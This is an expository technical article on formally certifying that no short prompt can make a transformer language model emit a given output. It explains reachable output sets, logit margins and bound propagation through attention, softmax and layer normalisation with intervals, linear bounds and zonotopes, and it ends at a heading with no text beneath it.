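# Certifying that no short prompt produces a given output from a transformer

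## What it means to certify that no short prompt produces a given output

A large language model is a neural network that takes text from a user, called the prompt, and adds to it one piece at a time. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, introduced in 2017.

Companies that deploy transformers want to know that certain outputs never appear, such as a private address from the training data or instructions for making a weapon. The usual check is to try prompts, by hand or with an automated search. This can show that an output is possible, but even a thousand failed attempts can't rule it out, because the next prompt may work.

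Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proofs, called certificates, that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces this style of argument to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by proving a fact about each instruction and then combining the facts. Many proofs about networks go layer by layer in much the same way. Researchers in the field have mostly studied image classifiers and small controllers, such as a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and came late to language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes research on the non-existence of adversarial prompts (prompts built to force bad behaviour) as still limited.

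### From a prompt to a score for every token

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are word pieces. Its vocabulary is the finite list of all $V$ possible tokens, where $V$ is typically in the tens of thousands. The model stores a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt. It also mixes in information about word order.

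The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write the block of a GPT-style model compactly. If $a_i$ is the vector that enters at position $i$, the vector $b_i$ that leaves is

$$b_i = c_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(c_i)), \qquad c_i = a_i + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(a))_i, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = s + W_{out}\,\mathrm{GeLU}(r + W_{in}\,x).$$

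LN, layer normalisation, subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by their spread and rescales the result with trained constants. GeLU is a smooth bent curve that acts on each number separately. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small network that treats each position on its own. Its matrices $W_{in}, W_{out}$ and vectors $r, s$ hold trained numbers, which belong to the model's weights. Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information:

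$$\mathrm{Attn}(a)_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,W_v a_j, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(a_j^\top W_{key}^\top W_q\, a_i\big)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\!\big(a_l^\top W_{key}^\top W_q\, a_i\big)} .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, so position $i$ receives a weighted average of the (transformed) vectors at positions up to and including its own. The vectors themselves determine the weights. Real models also divide the exponent by a constant and compute several such averages in parallel. Because $j\le i$, a position never draws on later ones, so the model predicts the next token at every position of a text in a single run.

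After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix with $V$ rows, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Under greedy decoding, the model appends the token with the highest logit to the text and runs again, until it produces a stop token. Unless there is a tie for the highest logit, each prompt then has exactly one output.

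### The reachable output set

The question of which outputs some prompt can produce has a natural form in control theory, the study of how an input signal can drive a machine from one state to another. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, set it up this way. The state is the text so far. Part of it, $x_0$, is fixed in advance: a half-finished sentence, say, or the operator's instructions to a chatbot. The control input is a prompt $u$ that someone is free to choose. In their experiments $u$ comes before $x_0$, though they note that the reverse order suits the case of an operator's instructions. A token sequence $y$ is reachable from $x_0$ if some $u$ makes the model write $y$ straight afterwards, by its own decoding and without the user typing $y$ for it. With a cap of $k$ tokens on the prompt, the reachable output set is

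$$R^k(x_0)=\{\,y : \text{some prompt } u \text{ with } |u|\le k \text{ makes the model continue with } y\,\}.$$

Earlier work by Soatto and colleagues considered only meaningful sentences. Bhargava and colleagues allow any sequence of tokens, and a certificate must do the same, since an attacker can type gibberish. The reachable sets grow with $k$, so a certificate for ten tokens also covers all shorter prompts, but not prompts of eleven tokens. Changing $x_0$ requires a new certificate.

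Nobody can compute $R^k(x_0)$ exactly for a large model once $k$ passes two or three, so researchers use two kinds of approximation. An under-approximation is a set of outputs known to be reachable, which a search builds by adding the output of each prompt it finds. An over-approximation is a computed set that provably contains all of $R^k(x_0)$, usually along with points that no prompt reaches.

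Bhargava and colleagues do both, the second only for a single attention layer. At a position in the fixed text, the layer's output is an average over the fixed text and the prompt. Take the output that the layer would give with no prompt at all, and split off the part that points away from the output one wants. The prompt has to cancel this part. Each prompt token contributes a vector of length at most $\sigma_v M_u$, where $M_u$ caps the length of the prompt's vectors and $\sigma_v$ is the most that $W_v$ stretches anything. Before normalisation its weight is at most $e^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ a similar product for the matrices $W_q$ and $W_{key}$. If the fixed text has total weight $g$ before normalisation, then $k$ prompt tokens can cancel a part of length at most

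$$k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,\sigma_v M_u ,$$

and when the part is longer than that, no prompt of $k$ tokens or fewer reaches the desired output. The allowance grows in proportion to $k$ and exponentially in $\alpha$, so it can become very generous. The theorem is also about hitting one exact set of vectors, whereas a token appears whenever the final vector falls anywhere in a whole region. It is a real bound on one layer and still some distance from a statement about text.

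A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. Albarghouthi defines soundness using sets. Let $f^s(X)$ be the exact set of outputs that a network produces on the inputs $X$, and $f^a(X)$ the set that the verifier computes. Soundness requires $f^s(X)\subseteq f^a(X)$. If an output is outside $f^a(X)$, then no input in $X$ produces it, but an output inside $f^a(X)$ may also be one that no input in $X$ produces. These definitions treat the network as a function on real numbers, but hardware rounds. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard (2020) suggesting that a network verified in exact arithmetic may misbehave at the level of bits, so a careful certificate allows for rounding error.

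### One number for a fixed target

Greedy decoding is a process, in which the model writes a token, reads it back and writes another. For a fixed target $y=y_1\dots y_n$ one can avoid following the process. Feed the model the prompt and the fixed text, then the target's own tokens, in one run. Write $\ell_j(t)$ for the logit of token $t$ at the place where the target's $j$-th token should come next. The margin at that place, and the margin of the whole prompt, are

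$$m_j(u)=\ell_j(y_j)-\max_{t\ne y_j}\ell_j(t), \qquad m(u)=\min_{1\le j\le n} m_j(u).$$

If every $m_j(u)$ is positive, greedy decoding writes $y_1$, so its next input matches the one in the single run and it writes $y_2$, and so on to the end. If some margins are negative, greedy decoding matches the target until the earliest negative margin, where it writes a different token. With margins of 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3 on a three-token target, the model gets the first two tokens right and the third wrong. The single run therefore shows whether greedy decoding produces the target. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which the software breaks by its own rule. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, define accessible sequences by the same token-by-token condition, except that they let the prompt be any sequence of vectors and require the output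 to stay the same under small changes to the prompt.

The question about all prompts now becomes an optimisation problem:

$$M_k=\max_{|u|\le k} m(u),$$

and $y$ is unreachable if $M_k<0$. Any prompt one tries gives a lower bound on $M_k$. A verifier works from the other side and computes an upper bound. If the upper bound is negative, the certificate is complete, whatever the exact value of $M_k$. In the vocabulary of Albarghouthi's book, the precondition is that $u$ has at most $k$ tokens, the postcondition is that some margin is negative, and a counterexample is a prompt that produces $y$.

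Because $m(u)$ is a minimum, it is enough to show that one target token cannot rank first at its position under any prompt, given the target tokens before it. This is often easier to try, but it can fail even when the property holds. Each target token may rank first under some prompt even though no single prompt makes them all rank first. The verifier then has to track how the margins vary together. Extending a string never raises its margin, so a certificate for a phrase also covers every longer output that begins with it.

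### How many prompts there are

With $V=50{,}000$ and $k=10$, there are $50{,}000^{10}\approx 10^{47}$ prompts of full length, and the shorter ones add only about one part in 50,000. Testing a billion prompts a second would take about $3\times10^{30}$ years. Bhargava and colleagues give vocabularies of 30,000 tokens for the Llama family and 65,536 for the Falcon family, which put the count at about $6\times10^{44}$ and $1.5\times10^{48}$. Since the set is finite, running every prompt would be a sound and complete verifier, and it is practical for prompts of one token.

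For ten-token prompts, the verifier has to reason about sets that contain all the prompts at once, along with inputs that are not prompts. The crudest choice is the set of all soft prompts, which are sequences of arbitrary vectors in place of token embeddings. Every ordinary prompt is also a soft prompt, so if no soft prompt produces a string, no text prompt does either. Meyer and colleagues prove their limits on soft prompts for this reason. But the set of soft prompts can be too large to rule out any output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in GPT-style transformers, for practically any setting of the weights, every desired sequence of output vectors can be produced by some sequence of input vectors. With GPT-2 they constructed inputs that decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which the model cannot have seen in training. Their construction controls the vector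 at every position, including those where a model generating text would read its own earlier output, and they state that the theorem does not directly apply to prompts made of tokens. The theorem still means that a useful over-approximation of the prompts has to keep some information about which vectors are embeddings of actual tokens, how many such embeddings there are, or how long the prompt is.

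### Topics, paraphrases and sampled decoding

People rarely care about one exact string. Someone who wants to protect a home address wants to protect it whether it is written with "Street" or "St.", and also when the model writes a polite sentence before it. A certificate that covers the address only as an immediate continuation of the prompt does not rule out that last case. *Imprompt* (2026), a paper on a language for programming with prompts, uses the notation $\mathrm{Mod}(\varphi)$ for the set of strings that satisfy a predicate $\varphi$. Certifying such a set requires $M_k<0$ for every string in it.

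Ruling out a dozen spellings of an output takes a dozen certificates. A topic may cover an astronomical number of strings, so the verifier has no single target to feed through the model and must either treat many continuations together or follow the model's own choices token by token. Someone also has to write $\varphi$, the property that defines the class. "Contains this phone number" is easy to state exactly, but checking "is a paraphrase of this recipe" would in practice probably take a second neural network, whose mistakes would become mistakes in the certificate. Albarghouthi, among others, thinks specifying the right property is harder than verifying it, and language seems a strong case for that view.

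Most deployed systems draw each token at random according to its probability instead of decoding greedily. Two calls with the same prompt can therefore return different outputs, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling any prompt can produce any string, and the useful question is how probable that string is.

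When the model samples, the margin still bounds the output's probability. Meyer and colleagues observe that a sequence greedy decoding cannot produce has at most a 50% chance under a stochastic strategy, because at some position another token is at least as likely as the target token. A more negative margin tightens this bound. If $M_k\le-\delta$, then for every prompt some target token has probability at most $1/(1+e^{\delta})$, and so does the whole string. For $\delta=5$, this is less than 0.7%. If a system samples only from the $K$ tokens with the highest logits, one can again prove the output impossible by showing that, for every prompt, some target token's logit is below the $K$-th highest.

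Meyer and colleagues also list beam search among the strategies their remark covers, which looks wrong for its usual deterministic form. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and returns the one with the highest total probability. Suppose outputs are two tokens long and the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. C follows B with probability 0.9, and no token follows A with probability above 0.1. Greedy decoding starts with A, but beam search always returns BC, because BC has probability 0.36 and any output starting with A has at most 0.06.

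*BEAVER* (2025) is a verifier that computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a property. The property can be anything a yes-or-no checker can decide. Extending this guarantee to every short prompt would require bounding the largest of these probabilities over all $10^{47}$ prompts.

### Certified, found, undecided

Work on a given target can end in three ways. If the upper bound on $M_k$ is negative, the string is certified as unreachable for these weights, this fixed text, this prompt length and this decoding rule. A search may instead find a prompt with a positive margin, which anyone can confirm by running the model. Time may also run out while the best margin found is negative and the upper bound is positive. For example, if the best prompt found has a margin of −4 and the verifier's upper bound is +60, the true maximum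 could be anywhere from −4 to +60, so neither the upper bound nor the failed search indicates whether the model can write the string.

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs many verifiers on the same problems. Many of the problems involving vision transformers, which are transformers that classify images, go undecided. The results tables of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) mark many of them with a question mark because no verifier settled them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists several, including numbers 118 and 119, on which one verifier proved the property in under two seconds and all the others returned no result. Every verifier had the same network and property, so the missing results came from the verifiers' methods and time limits.

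## How intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes pass through a transformer

Most verifiers that scale beyond very small networks use bound propagation. They start with a set that contains every allowed input, then compute for each operation a set that contains every value it can output, ending with a set that contains all reachable logits. They differ mainly in the shape of these sets, and the shape determines which relationships between values are preserved from one operation to the next.

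Each operation needs a rule that turns a set of inputs into a set of outputs. Researchers call such a rule an abstract transformer, a term unrelated to the transformer architecture. They derive most rules by hand, and one wrong rule invalidates every certificate that relies on it. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a procedure that checks rules mechanically and has proved some of them sound, including rules from DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes.

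### Intervals

The simplest set is a box, which gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Take a linear layer $y=Wx+b$ and a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$. The layer sends it into the box with

$$c' = Wc+b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every minus sign removed. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so it turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. GeLU, the activation in GPT-style models, needs slightly more care, because it dips to about −0.17 near −0.75 and the rule has to allow for the dip. Propagating a box costs about as much as running the model twice.

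These rules give the tightest possible bounds for a single number, but a box treats its coordinates as independent, which can make later bounds too loose. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1,1]$, and one layer computes $s=x_1+x_2$ and $t=x_1-x_2$, which both lie in $[-2,2]$. If the next layer adds them, the result is $2x_1$, which also lies in $[-2,2]$. Interval arithmetic adds the limits and gives $[-4,4]$, because it allows $s$ and $t$ to both equal 2. That is impossible, since $s=2$ requires $x_2=1$ and $t=2$ requires $x_2=-1$.

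### Linear lower and upper bounds

A verifier can avoid this by bounding each value above and below with linear functions of earlier values. To bound $s+t$, it substitutes the formulas for $s$ and $t$. The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the resulting range $[-2,2]$ is exact.

In general the verifier works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound. Suppose it has reached the expression $\sum_j \lambda_j z_j+\delta$ and needs an upper bound. Where $\lambda_j$ is positive it replaces $z_j$ by its upper line, and where $\lambda_j$ is negative by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input $x$ remains. If $x$ may differ from a point $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the upper bound is

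$$\lambda\cdot x_0+\delta+\epsilon\,\|\lambda\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

For a Euclidean ball, $\|\lambda\|_q$ is the ordinary length of $\lambda$, and for a box it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\lambda$.

For ReLU on $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the tightest upper line joins the graph's end points, $u(x-l)/(u-l)$. Any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 works as a lower line. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) described what they believe is the first verification method for transformers. They use the lower line $x$ when $u\ge|l|$ and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small. If the interval does not cross zero, ReLU is linear on it and the bounds are exact.

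Backward substitution suits the margin well because a verifier can start from the difference between the target's logit and one rival's, so that whatever the two logits have in common cancels. If the upper bound on this difference is negative for even one rival, the target token never ranks first on the prompts being checked. The attempt fails if no single rival beats the target on every prompt, even if each prompt has some rival that does.

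### Zonotopes

A zonotope carries the relationships forward instead. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges over $[-1,1]$:

$$x=c+G\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\in[-1,1]^n .$$

In the example, $x_1=\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2=\varepsilon_2$, so $s=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, $t=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$ and $s+t=2\varepsilon_1$. A linear layer maps $(G,c)$ exactly to $(WG,\,Wc+b)$. The range of a value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so the range of $s+t$ is $[-2,2]$.

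ReLU on an interval that crosses zero is not linear, so the rule encloses its graph in a slanted band and adds a fresh symbol for the position within the band. With $\lambda=u/(u-l)$ and $\mu=-ul/(2(u-l))$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ \in\ \lambda x+\mu+\mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}} .$$

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, whose true range is $[0,2]$. Intervals give $[0,3]$. In the zonotope, $x_1+x_2$ is never negative and passes through unchanged, while $x_1-x_2$ ranges over $[-1,1]$ and needs a band with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $\mu=\tfrac14$. The output is then

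$$1.25+0.75\,\varepsilon_1+0.25\,\varepsilon_2+0.25\,\varepsilon_3\ \in\ [0,\,2.5],$$

and backward linear bounds happen to give the same range. Athavale and colleagues print a band twice as thick, with $0.5+0.5\,\varepsilon_3$ in place of $0.25+0.25\,\varepsilon_3$. That is still sound, but their result, $[0,3]$, is no better than the interval answer.

The slanted band is also only one of many sound choices. Albarghouthi notes that richer shapes allow more and more rules, none of them better than the others in every case. He calls designing these rules an art, because it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

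Zonotopes can also take a lot of memory, because every GeLU adds a symbol, as does every ReLU whose input range crosses zero. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 3,072 hidden units per position, so its MLPs alone could add 36,864 symbols per prompt token. Practical verifiers occasionally merge small terms, which discards some of the relationships between values that make zonotopes useful.

Ordinary zonotopes fit a box of inputs, because their symbols vary independently, but they fit a Euclidean ball badly. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multi-norm zonotope for this case, in a verifier called DeepT. It adds to the ordinary symbols $\varepsilon$ a second group $\phi$, whose values must jointly satisfy $\|\phi\|_p\le1$, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2. A value $c+\alpha\cdot\phi+\beta\cdot\varepsilon$ then lies within $\|\alpha\|_q+\|\beta\|_1$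 of $c$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. If a value depends on 256 perturbed coordinates with a coefficient of $1/16$ each, it can move by $\|\alpha\|_2=1$ when $p=2$. An ordinary zonotope has to put a box around the ball, which allows a movement of 16.

### The product of a query and a key

Every multiplication in an MLP is by a fixed weight, so the linear rules cover it, but in an attention layer the verifier must also bound products of two uncertain numbers. Before softmax, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of a query vector $W_q a_i$ and a key vector $W_{key}a_j$, so it is a sum of terms $xy$ whose factors both depend on the prompt.

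Shi and colleagues bound each product between two planes. Let $x$ lie in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Since $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ and $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge0$, multiplying out gives

$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y .$$

They prove that no other planes have a smaller average gap to $xy$ over the rectangle. Evaluating the formulas takes a small, fixed amount of arithmetic, whereas earlier work on recurrent networks had to search for such planes by gradient descent. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still starts from the same planes.

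A bound can be loose in a particular case even when the average gap is small. Let the query entry be $q=1+e$ and the key entry be $k=1-e$, with the same $e\in[-1,1]$. Their product is $1-e^2$, so its true range is $[0,1]$. Both factors range over $[0,2]$, so interval multiplication gives $[0,4]$. The planes give the same range, since the lower one is 0 and the upper one is $2q=2+2e$, which reaches 4.

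A second pair of planes, anchored at the opposite corners, has the same average gap. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, observe that any blend of the two pairs also has that average gap, because the gap is a linear function of the plane. The second upper plane is $2k$, so the blend halfway between the two upper planes is $q+k=2$, and the enclosure shrinks from $[0,4]$ to $[0,2]$. Their verifier treats the blend as a free parameter for every product and tunes it to tighten the bounds on the final output. They argue that whether a proof succeeds depends on the gap at the worst input, and that the average over a rectangle is a poor guide to the gap at that point. Every choice of the parameter gives valid bounds, so the tuning can stop at any time and the bounds remain sound.

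They also derive curved bounds. With midpoints $m_x,m_y$ and half-widths $h_x,h_y$, the best convex quadratic lower bound is

$$xy+\frac{h_y}{2h_x}(x-m_x)^2+\frac{h_x}{2h_y}(y-m_y)^2-h_xh_y ,$$

whose average gap is $\tfrac23h_xh_y$, against $h_xh_y$ for the planes. Any plane tangent to it is a sound lower bound, so the point of tangency gives the verifier something else to tune. The tangent plane at the centre of the rectangle is the halfway blend.

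The zonotope method multiplies out the two expressions. Here the terms in $e$ cancel, leaving $1-e^2$. A zonotope cannot store a squared symbol, so the basic rule replaces $e^2$ with a new symbol in $[-1,1]$ and gets the range $[0,2]$. A more careful rule uses the fact that a square is never negative. It replaces $e^2$ with $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ and gets the true range, $[0,1]$.

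| Method | Enclosure of $(1+e)(1-e)$ |
|---|---|
| True range | $[0,1]$ |
| Intervals | $[0,4]$ |
| Planes of Shi and colleagues | $[0,4]$ |
| Halfway blend of Huang and colleagues | $[0,2]$ |
| Zonotope, basic product rule | $[0,2]$ |
| Zonotope, squares kept non-negative | $[0,1]$ |

The careful rule helps more in this example than it does in a real model, because with 100 noise symbols a product has 100 squares but 4,950 mixed terms such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$, which can have either sign. Polynomial zonotopes store squares and mixed terms as they are. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), which uses such sets to study models trained on incomplete data, notes that polynomial zonotopes can be added and multiplied exactly, while ordinary zonotopes can only be added exactly. But each product multiplies the number of terms, and finding the largest value of a polynomial over a box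 is a hard problem.

The slack in an attention score grows with the square of the half-width of the query and key entries. In the smallest GPT-2, each score is a sum of 64 products divided by 8. If every entry has a half-width of 0.1, the plane bounding each product is off by 0.01 on average, and the score by $64\times0.01/8=0.08$. If the half-width is 1, the score is off by 8. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 8 changes a weight before normalization by a factor of $e^8$, or nearly 3,000.

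### The softmax weights and their sum

If a position has the scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one can write its first attention weight in two ways:

$$p_1=\frac{e^{x_1}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne1}e^{x_j-x_1}} .$$

The two are equal, but they lead to different bounds. Take $n=10$ and let every score lie in $[-0.5,0.5]$, so that any two scores differ by at most 1. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator of the first form separately, the weight could be anywhere from 0.037 to 0.272. In the second form $x_1$ enters only through the differences, and the limits are

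$$\frac{1}{1+9e}\approx0.039 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+9e^{-1}}\approx0.232 ,$$

which the weight can actually reach.

These constant limits drop every connection between the weight and the prompt, so Shi and colleagues build linear ones, starting from the first form of softmax. They bound each exponential above by a chord and below by a tangent. The tangent must stay above zero, because otherwise the denominator could vanish and its reciprocal would have no upper limit. A tangent at $d$ is positive on all of $[l,u]$ only if $d<l+1$, so for wide ranges it must touch near the left end, and it then fits the right end very poorly. If a score ranges over $[-3,3]$, the tangent has to touch at about −2, and at the right end it gives roughly 0.8, while $e^3$ is about 20. Shi and colleagues then bound the reciprocal of the denominator, again with a chord and a tangent, and multiply it by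 the numerator using the product planes. Bounding the quotient $x/y$ directly is awkward, since the smallest gap between the quotient and a plane may occur inside the rectangle instead of at a corner. Bonaert and colleagues avoid that multiplication by using the second form of softmax.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, keep the curves for longer. Let $q$ be the denominator in the second form, and let $\underline p$ and $\overline p$ be the constant limits on the weight. The reciprocal curves upwards, so it lies below its chord:

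$$p_1=\frac1q\ \le\ \overline p+\underline p-\overline p\,\underline p\,q .$$

They substitute the sum of exponentials for $q$ instead of a line. This gives a concave upper bound, which a convex optimiser can handle, and any plane tangent to it is also an upper bound. They call these bounds ER, for exponential-reciprocal. Their second pair, LSE, uses the logarithm of $p_1$. This logarithm is already concave because it is minus the log-sum-exp function, so only the final exponential needs a chord. They prove that the LSE upper bound is never looser than the ER one, and that the same holds for the lower bounds when $n=2$.

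For two scores whose difference ranges over $[-2,2]$, the formulas give these limits at the point where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

| Bounds on the weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limits | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| ER | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| LSE | 0.324 | 0.665 |

In tests on synthetic scores, Wei and colleagues found that the linear upper bound assembled from the rules of Shi and Bonaert was worse than a constant by a factor of ten or more when the weight tends to be small. Those rules linearise at each step, so several small errors add up, whereas Wei and colleagues linearise only once, at the end. *GaLileo*, a framework from 2024, also relaxes softmax as one function of $n$ inputs and claims to be the first linear relaxation to do so. That claim seems too strong, because Wei's tangent planes already depended on all $n$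 scores.

Even tight bounds on each attention weight can give loose bounds on the layer's output, because they don't require the weights to add up to one. Here, the separate limits of 0.039 and 0.232 on the ten weights allow totals from 0.39 to 2.32. The attention layer uses these weights to average the value vectors. If all ten value vectors have the number 5 in some coordinate, the average there is 5 whatever the scores are, but a verifier that multiplies each 5 by its own weight interval computes an output range of 1.96 to 11.6.

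The error comes from the common offset, and one can remove it with algebra. Because $\sum_j w_j=1$, for any fixed number $\bar v$

$$\sum_j w_jv_j=\bar v+\sum_j w_j\,(v_j-\bar v),$$

and only differences from $\bar v$ still meet an uncertain weight. With $\bar v=5$ the bound is exact.

When the values differ, more of the loss remains. Let five of the ten values be $+1$ and five $-1$. Separate weight intervals allow an output as high as 0.96. If the weights must also sum to one, those on the $-1$ values total at least 0.196, which leaves at most 0.804 for the others, so the output is at most 0.61. The true maximum is 0.46, reached when the scores for the $+1$ values are all at the top of their range and those for the $-1$ values are all at the bottom. The sum constraint removes most of the excess. The rest remains because the intervals let each weight reach its extreme at a different setting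 of the scores.

Wei and colleagues note that Bonaert and colleagues enforce the constraint that the softmax weights sum to 1, while Shi and colleagues do not. In a zonotope each weight is a linear expression in the noise symbols, so the constraint is one linear equation in those symbols, and a verifier can discard combinations of symbol values that violate it. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps all the weights as functions of the same noise symbols in a polynomial zonotope, so a bound on the difference between two weights accounts for their joint range. The paper states that the literature has no sound set-level treatment of softmax, which overlooks DeepT, the method of Bonaert and colleagues, unless the claim is only about polynomial zonotopes.

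After bounding the attention weights, the verifier must multiply them by the value vectors, which also depend on the prompt, so it uses the planes for $xy$ again. In a single attention layer, the verifier therefore relaxes the products that form the softmax inputs, the exponentials and reciprocal within softmax, and the products of the attention weights and value vectors.

### Layer normalisation and the residual connection

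In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean $\mu$ is a linear step, so zonotopes and linear bounds handle it exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation needs a lower limit on

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon_s},$$

where $\epsilon_s$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every centred entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with an uncertainty of 0.5, then $\sigma$ is at least 0.5 and the division at most doubles anything. If the uncertainty exceeds 1, every entry could be zero on its own, the lower bound of each square is zero, and only $\epsilon_s$ remains. With the common value $10^{-5}$ the verifier has to allow for division by 0.003, which magnifies its input 316 times.

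Shi and colleagues derive the bounds on squares and square roots that standard normalisation needs, but in their main experiments they avoid them by training models whose normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. On Yelp restaurant reviews, a one-layer sentiment classifier with this simplified normalisation was right 91.5% of the time, against 91.7% with standard normalisation. Its certified radius, the distance one word's embedding can move with the label provably unchanged, averaged 0.483 in Euclidean distance, and the nearest real word that flipped the label was about 1.0 away. With standard normalisation the certified radius was 0.019 and the nearest such word was 15.4 away, so the proof covered only about 0.1% of the distance. A certificate for the simplified model does not apply to the standard one, and GPT-style models keep the division.

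Before its trained rescaling, layer normalisation outputs a vector of $d$ numbers with mean zero and standard deviation one, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value. In the smallest GPT-2, where $d=768$, this limit is 27.7, and a verifier can always cut the box off at ±27.7, however loose the earlier bounds are. But a box of that size contains every vector the normalisation can output, so it rules out nothing about the prompt.

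The residual connection, which adds each layer's input back to its output, has the same problem as the first example, because both terms of $c_i=a_i+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(a))_i$ depend on $a_i$. If the attention layer partly cancels a component of $a_i$, intervals still add the widths of the two terms. Linear bounds and zonotopes can account for the cancellation, to the extent that the relaxations inside the attention layer preserve it.

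### How looseness grows with depth

Suppose the matrix from the first example, which sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$, is applied twelve times. Two applications give $(2x_1,2x_2)$, so twelve multiply the input by $2^6=64$. Interval propagation doubles the half-widths of the box at each application, so it multiplies the initial half-width by $2^{12}=4{,}096$. For an input uncertainty of 0.001, the true output uncertainty is 0.064, but the interval bound is 4.1. A zonotope is exact here because every step is linear.

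A real network interleaves such matrices with relaxations, and no method keeps all the cancellations. If each of 12 blocks widened the enclosure by 10% more than necessary, the total excess would be a factor of 3.1, and at 50% it would be a factor of 130. The excess per block also grows as the intervals widen, because wider intervals make more ReLUs cross zero, increase the slack in products quadratically and loosen the softmax bounds until they rule out little. For example, in a softmax over ten scores that differ by at most 5, each weight could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.94.

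The direction of propagation matters for the same reason. A verifier that moves forward through the network stores upper and lower lines for each value in terms of the input. If the two lines coincide, they still coincide after a linear layer. After a ReLU they have different slopes, and each later matrix multiplies the gap between them by $|W|$. A verifier that moves backward multiplies by $W$ itself, so positive and negative entries can cancel. Shi and colleagues make this argument with a recursion that, as printed, omits the gap each activation opens, so a gap of zero at the input would stay zero throughout the network. The argument about $|W|$ holds despite this error.

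Propagating linear bounds backward through the whole network takes on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices for $n$ tokens and $m$ operations, because a value in an attention layer depends on every position. Shi and colleagues propagate bounds forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest, which cuts the count to about $m^2n$ when the perturbation touches only a few positions. On a small Yelp model, the fully forward method gave an average certified radius of 0.60. The fully backward and mixed methods both gave 0.95, but the mixed method took about a fifth as long as the fully backward one.

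Their main experiment shows how much the bounds loosen with depth in a trained transformer, even with the simplified normalisation. These are Euclidean radii for changes to a single word, averaged over ten Yelp sentences.

| Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
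| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column barely changes with depth, so a search over real words gives no sign that the deeper models are more fragile. The intervals lose a factor of about 1,400 with the second layer and 300 with the third. Losses this large are plausible because a value that passes through a block meets at least four matrices in a row, two in the attention layer and two in the MLP. If each widened the box sixfold, the block would widen it 1,296 times. The linear bounds lose a factor of 3.2 and then 2.1, and at three layers they cover 7% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the label.

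## What transformer verifiers have certified in experiments

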